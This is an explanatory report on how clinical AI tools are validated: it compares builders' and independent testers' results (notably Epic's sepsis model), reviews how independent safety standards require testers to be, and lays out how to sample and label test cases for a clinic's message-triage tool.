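In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's to two of Epic's decisions. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and hospitals bill inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Michigan used a definition closer to the one that Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use. Singh didn't accuse Epic of choosing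 easy patients, and he accepted that its analysis wasn't wrong: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis."

### Which alerts count

How much can timing matter? Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured it on 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They kept the model, the patients and the definition of sepsis fixed, and changed only which of the model's scores counted towards the result:

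- With every score up to the patient's discharge, the area under the curve was 0.87 and sensitivity was 79%.
- With only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the area was 0.62 and sensitivity was 38%.
- With only the scores from before staff had ordered any test or treatment that suggested they suspected sepsis, the area was 0.47, which is worse than chance, and sensitivity was 20%.

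The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient formally met the criteria. Counting scores that came after those orders can credit the model with detecting sepsis that staff had already suspected.

Part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 may occur because the record contains less information early in a stay. This makes prediction harder for any model, even one that ignores what the doctors are doing.

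Still, an outsider could test the same patients and report an area under the curve above Epic's own range or slightly worse than chance, depending on the rule. The rules aren't equally good, because a warning is more useful before doctors recognize sepsis themselves. But the 2021 gap between Epic and Michigan was at most 0.20, and the first change of rule alone moved the area by 0.25. The gap is therefore not enough to conclude that Epic's choice of patients made its results look better.

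### Which hospital

The model's performance also depends on the patients. Another group of researchers ran the same version at nine hospitals, on more than 800,000 encounters. The areas under the curve, which Patel and colleagues obtained from the researchers, ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

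One team tested the same model at all nine hospitals, so neither a change of tester nor a model upgrade can explain the spread of 0.18. Differences in the mix of easy and difficult patients can explain it, and differences in how hospitals record and treat illness may also contribute. But all nine hospitals scored below the bottom of Epic's range, so an unlucky choice of hospital doesn't fully explain Michigan's poor result.

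Patel and colleagues pooled these nine results with the two from Michigan and got an average of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). The eleven results are not fully independent, because the two Michigan studies covered overlapping periods at one hospital and must share many patients.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. Epic told outside researchers in an online meeting that its tests at three sites had given areas under the curve between 0.83 and 0.86.

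This time the builder's figures held up. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Two of the researchers, Andrew Wong and Singh, had worked on the unfavourable 2021 study, so the better result is hard to attribute to friendlier testers. To compare the hospitals, the team found the threshold at each one that gave 60% sensitivity.

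| Health system | Area under the curve | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The old version kept running in the background, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better at all four health systems. The old version's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so at one health system it did slightly better than Epic had ever claimed. Comparing Epic's current figures with Michigan's from 2021 would mean comparing two different products.

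The last column of the table complicates the results. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the new version's scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because the scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues followed that advice and left out patients who developed sepsis within the hour and had no blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those patients counted as missed, the sensitivity there would fall from 60% to 42% (0.70 × 60%). The exclusion is defensible, because there is little time to predict sepsis that develops within an hour of arrival. But the builder's advice affected which cases an outside team tested, and a reader who looks only at the area under the curve won't notice.

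Another difficulty is that the alerts were live. The study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could be counted as correct partly because it had prompted those orders. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates after the launch stayed in line with earlier ones, which is somewhat reassuring, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

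All four health systems in this test had retrained the model on their own patients' data before using it, which makes them builders too. The researchers were independent of Epic, but they worked for these health systems. This overlap is hard to avoid given Epic's complaint about tuning in 2021, because a hospital that follows the vendor's advice to adapt a model is no longer fully independent.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without retraining it, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. Clinicians couldn't see the scores, so the alerts couldn't influence the diagnosis. The area under the curve was 0.86, at the top of Epic's range, which is probably the cleanest confirmation of a builder's figure for the sepsis model. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends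 for a first evaluation, sensitivity was 62% and the positive predictive value was 14.5%.

The study's 0.86 comes from taking one score per patient, the highest in the relevant period. When Tuttle and colleagues instead assessed the model hour by hour, checking whether its recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the area under the curve was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each correct one instead of six. They argue that the usual method of one score per patient makes a model look better than it is, partly because patients without sepsis tend to go home quickly and so have fewer chances to set off a false alarm.

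Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got higher areas under the curve, between 0.75 and 0.85 when they looked 12 hours ahead. Their hospitals had retrained the model and the researchers grouped the scores differently, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement comes from method.

The result also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the new version on patients at Mass General Brigham hospitals and tested it on 198,494 later encounters, again with the scores hidden from clinicians. The area under the curve was 0.94 under the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the research definition used to train the model, and 0.85 under a public health definition. The number of patients with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending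 on the definition. A builder or a critic could therefore choose the definition that best supported their case.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's timing check. Under the research definition, counting only scores from before staff ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not change the area under the curve. Counting only scores from before the first lactate test lowered it to 0.75. The new version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than the old one did, but it may still depend on them somewhat.

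### Epic's other tools

Sepsis could be an unusual case, since doctors disagree about what it is and when it starts. Patel and colleagues compared Epic's figures with outsiders' for several other tools:

| What the tool predicts | Outside studies | Area reported by Epic | Average area in outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration on the ward | 7 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
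| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 3 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration tool did almost exactly as well as Epic had reported. So did a tool that predicts death in intensive care, which scored 0.89 in the only outside study, compared with 0.90 in Epic's own figures. Epic's figures were clearly too high for the tools covering missed appointments and end-of-life care, and a little too high for the readmission tool.

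Some of the falls look smaller when you account for which patients the outside evaluators tested. The end-of-life average combines a study of 215,731 older adults, with an area under the curve of 0.82, and two studies of about 2,150 cancer patients in total, with areas of 0.73 and 0.71. The averaging method gives small studies considerable weight when results vary this much, so the cancer studies lower the average. Most people with advanced cancer are at high risk of dying, and ranking them against one another is harder than telling them apart from healthy people of the same age. For the broad group of older adults, the fall from Epic's figure is 0.07, about half the fall calculated from the average.

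The readmission average likewise includes 467 patients who were receiving antibiotics outside hospital, for whom the tool did no better than chance. In the four general groups of US inpatients, the areas under the curve ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, close to Epic's 0.73. An outside evaluator also selects cases, and may select harder ones than the builder had in mind. Results on those cases can help a cancer clinic decide whether to use the tool, but they aren't a fair check on what the builder reported.

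Selective publication could bias the comparison in either direction. Patel and colleagues suspect that researchers are less likely to publish unfavourable results. If so, the outside averages are too high and the true falls are larger. But a striking failure of a famous product may be easier to publish than a routine confirmation of earlier results, which would make the falls look larger than they are. Checking this would require a list of all the tests that hospitals have run, and most hospitals have no reason to announce theirs.

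### Commercial systems on the same images

An outsider can remove some of these doubts by testing several companies' products on the same patients. Researchers have done this with software for diabetic eye disease. Diabetes can damage the retina, so screening programmes regularly photograph patients' eyes, and the software picks out those who may need to see a specialist.

*Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* (Cleland, Tufail and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 US study that tested seven systems from five companies. Sensitivity for disease serious enough to need referral ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%, and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%. The systems did worse than in the companies' own reported tests.

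Every system was tested on the same images against the same reference standard, so differences in patients can't explain why one caught so much more disease than another. Some of the gap may come from the companies setting different thresholds. The drop from the companies' own figures is harder to interpret because the companies had tested on other patients. As in the comparison between Epic and Michigan, differences in patients could explain some of the drop.

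The researchers withheld the companies' names at the companies' request, so a clinic that already used one of the seven systems couldn't find out whether it had the one that missed 14% of the referable disease or the one that missed 49%.

By contrast, when the English NHS considered such software for its national eye screening programme, researchers independent of the vendors ran the comparison. They used images that the programme had collected from an ethnically diverse population and one standardised grading method. They published the results in 2025 and shared them with the officials who decide what the programme buys. Cleland and colleagues present this study as a model. Some of them worked on it, so their praise is not independent, but their reasons can be judged on their merits.

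Cleland and colleagues recommend including only companies that agree to have their results published under their own names. They concede that this creates a selection problem, because a company that expects to do badly can decline. The remaining systems would then look better than the market as a whole, and their builders' claims would seem to hold up more often than they do. To address this, the researchers propose publishing a list of every company invited and how each replied. Buyers could then see which companies stayed away and ask them why, though they still wouldn't know how good the missing systems are.

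### Falls without a change of tester

Clinical results can fall even when the same people run both tests, so a fall under an outside tester is not necessarily the builder's doing. In *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained three models to recognise a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, each on images from a different US hospital, and then tested all three at every hospital. Each model did substantially worse at the other hospitals than at the one whose images it was trained on. The researchers had built all three models and had nothing to gain from a poor result, so the change of hospital must account for the fall.

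They attributed it to differences between the hospitals' patients. On images from a Boston hospital, the gap in the area under the curve between white and Black patients was 0.024 for the model trained there, and 0.043 and 0.109 for the two models trained elsewhere.

Research on kidney disease gives similar examples. In *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 169 studies of AI models. They describe one model whose area under the curve was 0.93 on patients from the original source and 0.85 on patients from elsewhere. Another model fell from 0.903 to 0.851 on a related measure. In each case a single study reported both figures, so a drop of 0.05 to 0.08, as large as some of those in outside tests of Epic's tools, can evidently happen with no outsider involved.

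There is decent evidence for several causes of a fall in results. Kamran and colleagues isolated the effect of the timing of the scores, Dutta and colleagues that of the definition of the disease, and Tuttle and colleagues that of the way predictions are counted. The study of nine hospitals and the X-ray experiment show the effect of changing hospitals, and Wong and colleagues separated the effect of a new version from that of new patients. None of these studies isolates the effect of the builder choosing the test cases.

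To measure how much of a fall in clinical results comes from the builder's selection of cases, someone would have to draw a fresh sample of patients from the hospitals where the builder ran its test. They would then test the same version with the builder's own definitions, so that a fall could come only from the selection or from chance. This would be the clinical counterpart of the attempt to recreate ImageNet's test set. An outsider couldn't do this for the first Epic model, because Epic hadn't identified the three health systems that supplied its data. Selecting cases can certainly change a score, and the experiments on images show that it can matter a great deal, but how much of any particular clinical fall it explains is unknown.

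### How often anyone checks

Most medical AI has no outside test result to dispute. Of the 169 kidney studies, 136 had no identifiable independent test set, not even one the builders had held back from their own data. Twelve held back some of their patients, and 17 tested at other institutions or in other places. Suleiman and colleagues classed only four as using an independent outside cohort. Using a standard checklist, they rated the evaluation in 164 of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

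Several of the kidney studies reported accuracy at or near 100%, mainly on small, heavily reused public datasets. In 122 of the 169 studies, the model identified kidney disease that the patient already had, often from laboratory results taken at about the time of diagnosis. Many of these studies called this "prediction", which is a harder task. The sepsis model had a similar but more serious timing problem.

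In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and medical journals for every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Twelve had posted results, and three had been studied for outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

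The other devices may still have been tested. Builders usually give the FDA results from stored data, and Lunde's search would miss any trial that nobody registered or linked to the device by name. Wu and colleagues had reviewed the FDA's public summaries of 130 devices approved between 2015 and 2020. Of these, 126 had been evaluated only on data from before the device was in use. The summaries for 59 devices didn't give the number of patients, and among the rest, the median was 300. The main problem, then, is that outsiders lack the means to check the tests that builders have done.

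Reviews like this also have selection rules, which can affect their counts. In *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026) concluded from 275 publications that prospective and external validation were both uncommon. They favoured publications that mentioned prospective trials, reviews, real-world use or costs, so the scarcity of prospective tests is probably real. But they set aside publications whose only distinguishing feature was external validation, which weakens their evidence that it is rare. The kidney review didn't filter studies this way, so it is a better guide to how common external validation is.

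The systems that outsiders have tested are also an unrepresentative sample. Epic's sepsis model attracted attention because hundreds of hospitals were using it, and those hospitals had the records researchers needed to test it. A tool used at a single clinic, like the doctor's, is too little known and has too little data to attract an outside team. The average fall among tested systems is therefore a poor guide to how her tool would perform, and her hospital committee would do better to arrange a second test than to subtract a standard few points from her figure.

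## What do safety standards require of testers, and do separate testers help?

If the hospital committee wants a second test of the doctor's message-sorting tool, it could ask a colleague from her clinic, the quality department or an outside firm. An outside firm will probably cost the most and take the longest, so the committee needs a way to decide how much independence is worth paying for. Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems and spacecraft software have faced the same choice for decades. Their usual rule is that the more harm a failure could do, the less connected the tester should be to the builder.

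### The grades in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep people safe, such as a controller that shuts down a reactor when the pressure gets too high. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in 1998 and revised it in 2010. Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and higher levels require greater reliability. Before anyone is exposed to the hazard, one or more assessors must judge whether the system is safe enough, which the standard calls a functional safety assessment. The SIL determines how independent the assessors should be.

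A late draft of the first edition, IEC (1997), sets out the minimum grades for the design and construction of the system:

| Who carries out the assessment | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Highly recommended | Highly recommended for familiar designs | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Independent department | No recommendation | Highly recommended for unfamiliar designs | Highly recommended for familiar designs | Not recommended |
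| Independent organisation | No recommendation | No recommendation | Highly recommended for unfamiliar designs | Highly recommended |

"Unfamiliar" covers little experience with similar designs, greater complexity, a novel design or technology, and a lack of standard features. When these factors apply, the lower of the two possible grades counts as not recommended. A company could still use a lower grade than the table recommends if it wrote down its reasons.

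The 2010 edition keeps the same pattern but has firmer wording. Its grades are "minimum required" or "insufficient", according to the table reproduced in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a supplier's guide.

A companion table in the draft covers other stages, such as hazard analysis and operation. It has the same grades but assigns them by possible harm instead of by SIL. The four typical categories of harm are a minor injury, a serious permanent injury or one death, several deaths, and very many deaths.

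The grades are less strict than their names suggest. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), which adapts the standard for American mines, defines an independent person as someone who neither takes part in nor is directly responsible for the phase of work being assessed. A colleague who helped the doctor decide which messages count as urgent could therefore assess the later work of writing the prompt. A third party, the highest grade in the mining version, can be a division or subsidiary of the same company if it has separate management and resources. IEC's draft similarly allows an "independent organisation" to be in-house.

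### Who picks the tests

The IEC table applies to the assessor, who might not be the person who chooses the tests. The draft leaves the degree of independence for verification to each industry's standards.

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a set of course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes a typical assessment. One or two people prepare for a few days and then spend a day or two on site. They spot-check the main documents, interview staff, and ask whether the methods were appropriate and whether anything was overlooked. An assessor with the highest grade of independence could do all this for a system whose builder had chosen every test case. The assessor could object to the selection only by noticing what was missing from the builder's records.

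Sammarco and Fries go further by having the independent assessor select the verification and validation tests and watch them run. They also want each test case, at every level, to trace back to the risk analysis and the written requirements.

Under the engineering standard IEEE 1012, managerial independence includes the choice of what to examine, but not every arrangement that goes by the name of independent verification and validation (IV&V) provides it. The National Academies committee on the Space Shuttle's software found four forms in use:

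| Form | Who does the testing | Independence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | A team outside the developer, reporting to a part of the customer's organisation that isn't developing the software | Technical, managerial and financial |
| Modified | A separate company, with direction and money from the same office that manages the developer | Some technical and managerial |
| Internal | A team in the developer's company, under different managers | Some technical and managerial |
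| Embedded | A team in the developer's company, under the same managers | Only what the testers' own integrity provides |

Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, point out that under the 1998 edition of IEEE 1012, only the classical form of independent verification and validation has all three kinds of independence (technical, managerial and financial).

Less independent forms of testing remain in use because separating testers from developers has drawbacks. The US Air Force told the Shuttle committee that the further testers were from daily development, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. Internal testers also need less time to learn the system, but they share the developers' company culture and may overlook the same things.

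The Shuttle programme combined the modified and internal forms. One of its outside contractors, Intermetrics, concentrated on the ascent and descent software and examined other parts only occasionally, after the programme had identified them as a pressing issue. So the people whose work Intermetrics checked had considerable influence over what it examined.

### NASA's current practice

At NASA today, different people decide which projects get IV&V and what the testers examine. *SWE-141*, a requirement in NASA's software engineering handbook, makes IV&V compulsory for human spaceflight, for projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime, and for certain others, such as those carrying significant radioactive material. Some smaller projects also need it if their payloads are important enough.

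A senior official can add further projects. That official used to be NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance, but in the latest version it is the head of the mission directorate, which runs the missions.

Once a project is on the list, the IV&V team assesses its risks and decides which software behaviours to analyse. The team has its own chain of command and budget, and it can't belong to a company associated with the developer. But it negotiates its plan with the project, so its control isn't absolute. If NASA runs short of central funding, the project must pay for IV&V itself or obtain a formal waiver.

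The testers also have instructions that should counteract the habit of testing mainly what the builder expected. According to NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the team's technical framework, they should ask whether the software will do what it is supposed to do, avoid doing what it isn't supposed to do, and respond as expected under adverse conditions. For the doctor's tool, these would include unfinished messages like the one she left out of her test.

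### Impartial but not independent

ISO/IEC 17020 is the international standard for inspection bodies, which examine products, installations or processes and decide whether they meet requirements. The old edition sorted these bodies into types A, B and C by independence. A new edition, which ISO (2026) published in March, has only "Type A" and "Type non-A". Bodies accredited under the old edition have three years to switch, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*.

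The new edition requires inspection bodies of every type to be impartial. According to NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's accreditation authority, an inspection body must keep looking for threats to its impartiality, including those from its staff's relationships, and show how it removes or reduces them. It also can't pay inspectors in a way that influences their results.

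A Type A body must also be independent of the parties involved. It can't design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects, or similar competing items. It can't be part of a legal entity that does any of these things. The standard also restricts links through shared owners, board members and senior managers.

A Type non-A inspection body can belong to the company whose products it inspects if the company keeps inspection separate from its other work. The same person can't both design and inspect an item unless the inspection scheme's rules explicitly allow it and it doesn't compromise the results.

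One body can be Type A for some inspections and Type non-A for others, so a certificate that names the type means little unless it also names the item inspected. For the hospital, the ban on using similar products matters most. A neighbouring hospital that uses a rival message-sorting tool couldn't be a Type A body for this inspection, even though it might seem an ideal outside tester.

### Which grade the doctor's tool would need

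None of these standards was written for a tool like the doctor's, but the committee can use them as a rough guide:

| Possible tester | Closest grade in IEC 61508 | Closest form of IV&V | Closest type in ISO/IEC 17020:2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | None | None | Neither, unless a scheme allows it |
| A clinic colleague who didn't work on the tool | Independent person | Embedded | Non-A |
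| The hospital's quality department | Independent department | Internal | Non-A |
| An outside firm that answers to the committee and makes or uses no such tools | Independent organisation | Classical | A |

The SIL table doesn't help much with choosing among them. At SIL 1, the lowest level, IEC 61508 allows a function that rarely has to act to fail up to one time in ten, and it sets much stricter limits for functions in frequent use. The doctor's tool, with the 12% miss rate from the earlier example, wouldn't reach even SIL 1.

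The table based on harm is easier to apply. If the tool misses a message about a blood clot and nobody else reads it in time, one patient could die. For harm of that severity, the tester must be at least an independent person if the design is familiar, or an independent department if it isn't. The doctor's own test meets neither requirement. A commercial language model with a new prompt is complex, novel and far from standardised, so the committee should ask for a tester at least as independent as the quality department.

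This result may still be too lenient. IEC's categories describe what happens when a safety system fails to act, and one failure at a chemical plant can kill many people. The doctor's tool would harm patients one at a time, over thousands of messages. If 50 hospitals adopted it, those harms could add up to several deaths, which would give the committee a reasonable argument for an outside organisation.

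### Do separate testers find more errors?

The standards rest mostly on engineers' experience, with little experimental evidence to support them. In 1999, Arthur, Gröner, Hayhurst and Holloway published an experiment that compared two software development efforts. Both included verification and validation, but only one had independent people do it.

According to Arthur and Nance's summary of the results, the development effort with independent checkers found errors a full phase earlier, and removing them took half as much work. The finished software worked more correctly and had better documentation. The development process also varied less, a statistically significant difference.

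These results favour separation, but they don't settle how much it helps. The summary gives no fault counts, so it doesn't show whether the independent checkers found more errors, or how many more. With only two efforts to compare, it is also hard to separate the effect of independence from differences between the teams. And the independent checkers did much more than choose tests. For example, they found ambiguous statements in the requirements and design documents, and insisted that the developers deal with the problems they reported. So the experiment can't show what would happen if an outsider only chose the test cases.

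Arthur and Nance wrote for people who build computer simulations, a field that made little use of independent verification and validation. They mainly argue that a quality group inside the developer's organisation has little influence when quality and the schedule conflict. The group eventually reports to the same senior manager as the developers, and that manager also has to deliver on time and within budget. A hospital could easily have this problem if the doctor and the quality department both report to a medical director who has already announced the tool.

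The statistics they offer are weaker than this argument. They cite a 1995 survey in which only 16% of software projects finished on time and within budget, and 31% were cancelled. This shows that projects often went badly, but not that independent testers would have improved the results. The survey also mainly measured delays and overspending, whereas the hospital committee is worried about an inflated accuracy figure.

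Cost is the usual objection to separate testers. Arthur and Nance cite an estimate that independent verification and validation (IV&V) adds 10% to 18% to the cost of development. A 1981 study found that projects recovered 92% to 180% of what they spent on IV&V when it began at the requirements stage, but only 20% to 28% when it began at the coding stage. The savings came from catching errors before they spread into later work. The hospital's second test would start after the doctor had finished the tool, so it is unlikely to pay for itself this way.

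The Air Force told the Shuttle committee that its IV&V teams had found errors that everyone else would have missed, and that developers worked more carefully when they knew a capable team would check their work. The Air Force had already chosen to pay for IV&V, so its testimony deserves only some weight. Separation also does not guarantee that people will make different mistakes, since programmers who never spoke to one another have made errors on the same inputs.

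### The Nimrod safety case

Testers can be formally independent and still fail to check properly. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft in service since 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* gives the immediate cause as fuel touching something very hot, in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach and that had no fire protection.

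The aircraft had a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the summary of the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a separate defence company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005, and Haddon-Cave considered it the best opportunity to find design flaws that had lain dormant for years.

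Each party relied on work that another hadn't done. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", but gave the impression at the handover that it had finished. The project team accepted this and signed off the work. It then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated the fire risk as tolerable. QinetiQ never clarified its role and didn't check how BAE Systems had assessed the risks, but still supported the sign-off. A widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years underlay all these failures.

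The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The review held BAE Systems substantially responsible and QinetiQ partly to blame.

As a separate company, QinetiQ would have qualified for the highest grade in IEC's table, but it had no defined job and didn't examine the evidence seriously. IEC's draft requires the plan for an assessment to state who will do it, what it covers, what it will produce, and how independent and competent the assessors are. That rule might have helped, because it would have made it harder to leave QinetiQ's role vague, but it wouldn't have made anyone read the evidence more sceptically.

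Independence wasn't the only problem. The review's *XV230 Chapter 13* describes how reorganisation and savings targets had made safety a lower priority at the Ministry. One disaster also can't show how often independent advisers fail, because nobody holds an inquiry when an adviser catches a fault in time.

The Ministry accepted 80 of 84 recommendations. Haddon-Cave (2009) noted with approval in the *Nimrod Review* that they included a new independent airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases.

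The hospital committee could make the same mistake if the doctor tests her tool, the quality department reviews her report, and an outside consultant confirms that the review took place. The committee would see three signatures, but only the doctor would have looked at any messages. The committee should ask each person which messages they examined and who chose those messages.

### Testing without written requirements

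These standards assume a written specification of what the system must do. If a controller must shut down a reactor when the pressure goes above 10 bar, a tester who has never met the builder can write test cases at 9.9, 10 and 10.1 bar and know the correct result for each.

The doctor's tool has no such requirement. "Flag urgent messages" doesn't specify which messages are urgent, so a tester can't work out the correct answers from it. Her prompt is more detailed but a poor substitute, because test cases derived from it would miss any kind of emergency she forgot to mention.

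Lundteigen gives several reasons why the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 doesn't permit AI in safety functions. The specification of a trained system is only implicit in its training data, so it's vaguer than a conventional one. Engineers also can't review a trained system as they would ordinary code, and its behaviour is harder to predict. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, identifies some ways of using AI in safety functions, and work is under way to turn it into a formal standard.

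Much of the older practice still applies because it doesn't depend on how the system works inside. A hospital can require more independent testers where the possible harm is greater, keep the testing budget out of the builder's control and let the testers decide what to examine.

An assessor who distrusts the tests of conventional software can also read the requirements and the code, but the doctor's committee can learn little about the tool except by running it on messages. A biased choice of messages therefore does more damage.

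The grader also has more power than in conventional testing. The reactor controller's requirement determines the right answer, whoever runs the test. In the clinic, the person who labels a message "urgent" decides what the tool was supposed to do with it. If the quality department picks new messages but asks the doctor to label them, she is still writing the specification, so the department's own clinicians should label them instead.

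The tester can also choose test cases by starting from the possible harm. Sammarco and Fries want test cases to trace back to the risk analysis as well as to the requirements, and a risk analysis is possible even when nobody can fully specify the right behaviour. The quality department could list the conditions that would kill or seriously injure a patient who waited until Monday for a reply, and then look for messages from patients who had them. This would probably find the message from the transplant patient who had run out of white capsules, which a search for "chest pain" would miss. But the list covers only dangers that somebody thought of, so the tester also needs messages picked without a particular danger in mind.

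## How should the test cases for a clinical AI system be chosen?

Suppose the quality department agrees to test the doctor's message-sorting tool, using a year of patient messages to produce a figure that the hospital committee can rely on. People choose and label cases differently once they know how the tool handles them, so each decision should come before anyone has seen results that could sway it. The doctor should make as few of these decisions as possible.

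Most of the steps below appear in advice from the FDA or in *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets* (Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues, 2022), a list of principles agreed on with an expert group advising UK screening programmes. Much of this advice is about medical images, but it also applies to messages with a few changes.

### Fixing the use and the pass mark

The committee starts by writing a usable description of what the tool is for. For example, it could write that the tool sorts every message adult patients send through the portal, that a nurse reads flagged messages within an hour, and that "urgent" means the patient needs to speak to a clinician the same day.

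Then the committee sets the pass mark. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), FDA asks manufacturers to set success criteria before the test and to justify them clinically. A result above the mark generally isn't enough, because it could be luck. One accepted method is to compare the lower end of the confidence interval with the mark. If the committee wants a sensitivity of at least 85%, the doctor's 18 out of 20 fails, because the interval around her 90% starts at about 70%.

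The doctor should advise on this document, but the committee should control it. Otherwise, she could narrow the intended use when a weakness shows up. For example, after the tool misses the transplant patient who has run out of capsules, she could change "adult patients" to "adult patients without complex conditions", which would remove the miss from the results. The restriction may be sensible, but it is a new claim that needs its own test. The clinic would also have to find another way to handle the excluded patients' messages.

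### Listing and drawing the messages

Next, someone in the records office exports every message that fits the intended use. This list is the sampling frame. It should include messages in other languages, messages with only a photograph and two words, and messages that a patient's daughter sent on his behalf. If the doctor supplies the list, it will probably come from a folder she has already tidied, and even a random sample from that folder would miss any messages she had left out.

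The records office also has to remove the messages the doctor used to develop the tool. That may not be enough, because the same patients write repeatedly. Chalkidou and colleagues warn of this in screening, where a person's old images can be in the development data and their new ones in the test set. Removing everyone whose messages the doctor used would solve this, but it would also remove many of the clinic's sickest patients, who probably write most often. A better option is to test on messages that arrived after she finished the tool, and to report separately how it did on patients who were new to it.

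The records office then draws the test messages, either at random or as a consecutive series. It should record a random draw in enough detail that anyone can repeat it. If it uses a consecutive series, someone other than the doctor has to fix the starting date in advance, since a builder could choose a date just after the winter weeks, when many breathless patients write in.

Either method requires a lot of reading when urgent messages are rare. If 2% of the clinic's messages are urgent, the graders must read about 3,000 to find 60. For rare diseases, Chalkidou and colleagues suggest a hybrid design that takes a consecutive series of people and keeps everyone with the disease but only a random sample of the rest. This suits a screening programme whose records already show who had cancer. The clinic doesn't know which messages were urgent until a clinician has read them, so it would need a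 rough substitute for the clinician's judgement, such as whether the patient visited the emergency department soon afterwards.

This kind of enrichment can mislead unless someone corrects for it. Suppose the clinic received 10,000 messages, and 400 of them were followed by an emergency department visit within a week. The graders read all 400 and find 100 urgent messages, of which the tool catches 95. They also read a random 1,000 of the other 9,600 and find 10 urgent messages, of which the tool catches 6.

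Each message in the second group stands for 9.6 messages, so its 10 urgent messages represent 96, of which the tool would catch about 58. The corrected sensitivity is (95 + 57.6) / (100 + 96), or 78%. Adding the two groups without this weighting would give 101 out of 110, or 92%. The correction is possible only because the records office knows what share of each group it drew. It also makes the estimate less certain, because ten messages now carry almost half the weight.

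### Labelling without the tool's answers

The quality department's clinicians decide which messages were urgent, and they finish before anyone runs the tool. Two of them label each message separately and a third settles disagreements. They should have the patient's chart open so they can recognise emergencies that aren't clear from the text alone. If the doctor did the labelling, the tool would be marked correct on any emergency that she and the tool both missed.

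In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to report how many clinicians labelled the cases, their qualifications, what information they had and how much they disagreed. The level of disagreement helps the committee interpret the tool's score. If two clinicians disagree about one message in ten, a difference of a few points may depend on whose judgement was used.

Some right answers can be known only later. Chalkidou and colleagues point out that people whose breast scans look normal don't have biopsies, so researchers need to follow them up to find the cancers the scan missed. The quality department could similarly check what happened to patients whose messages its clinicians labelled non-urgent. It should check all of them or a random sample, not only those whose messages the tool labelled differently.

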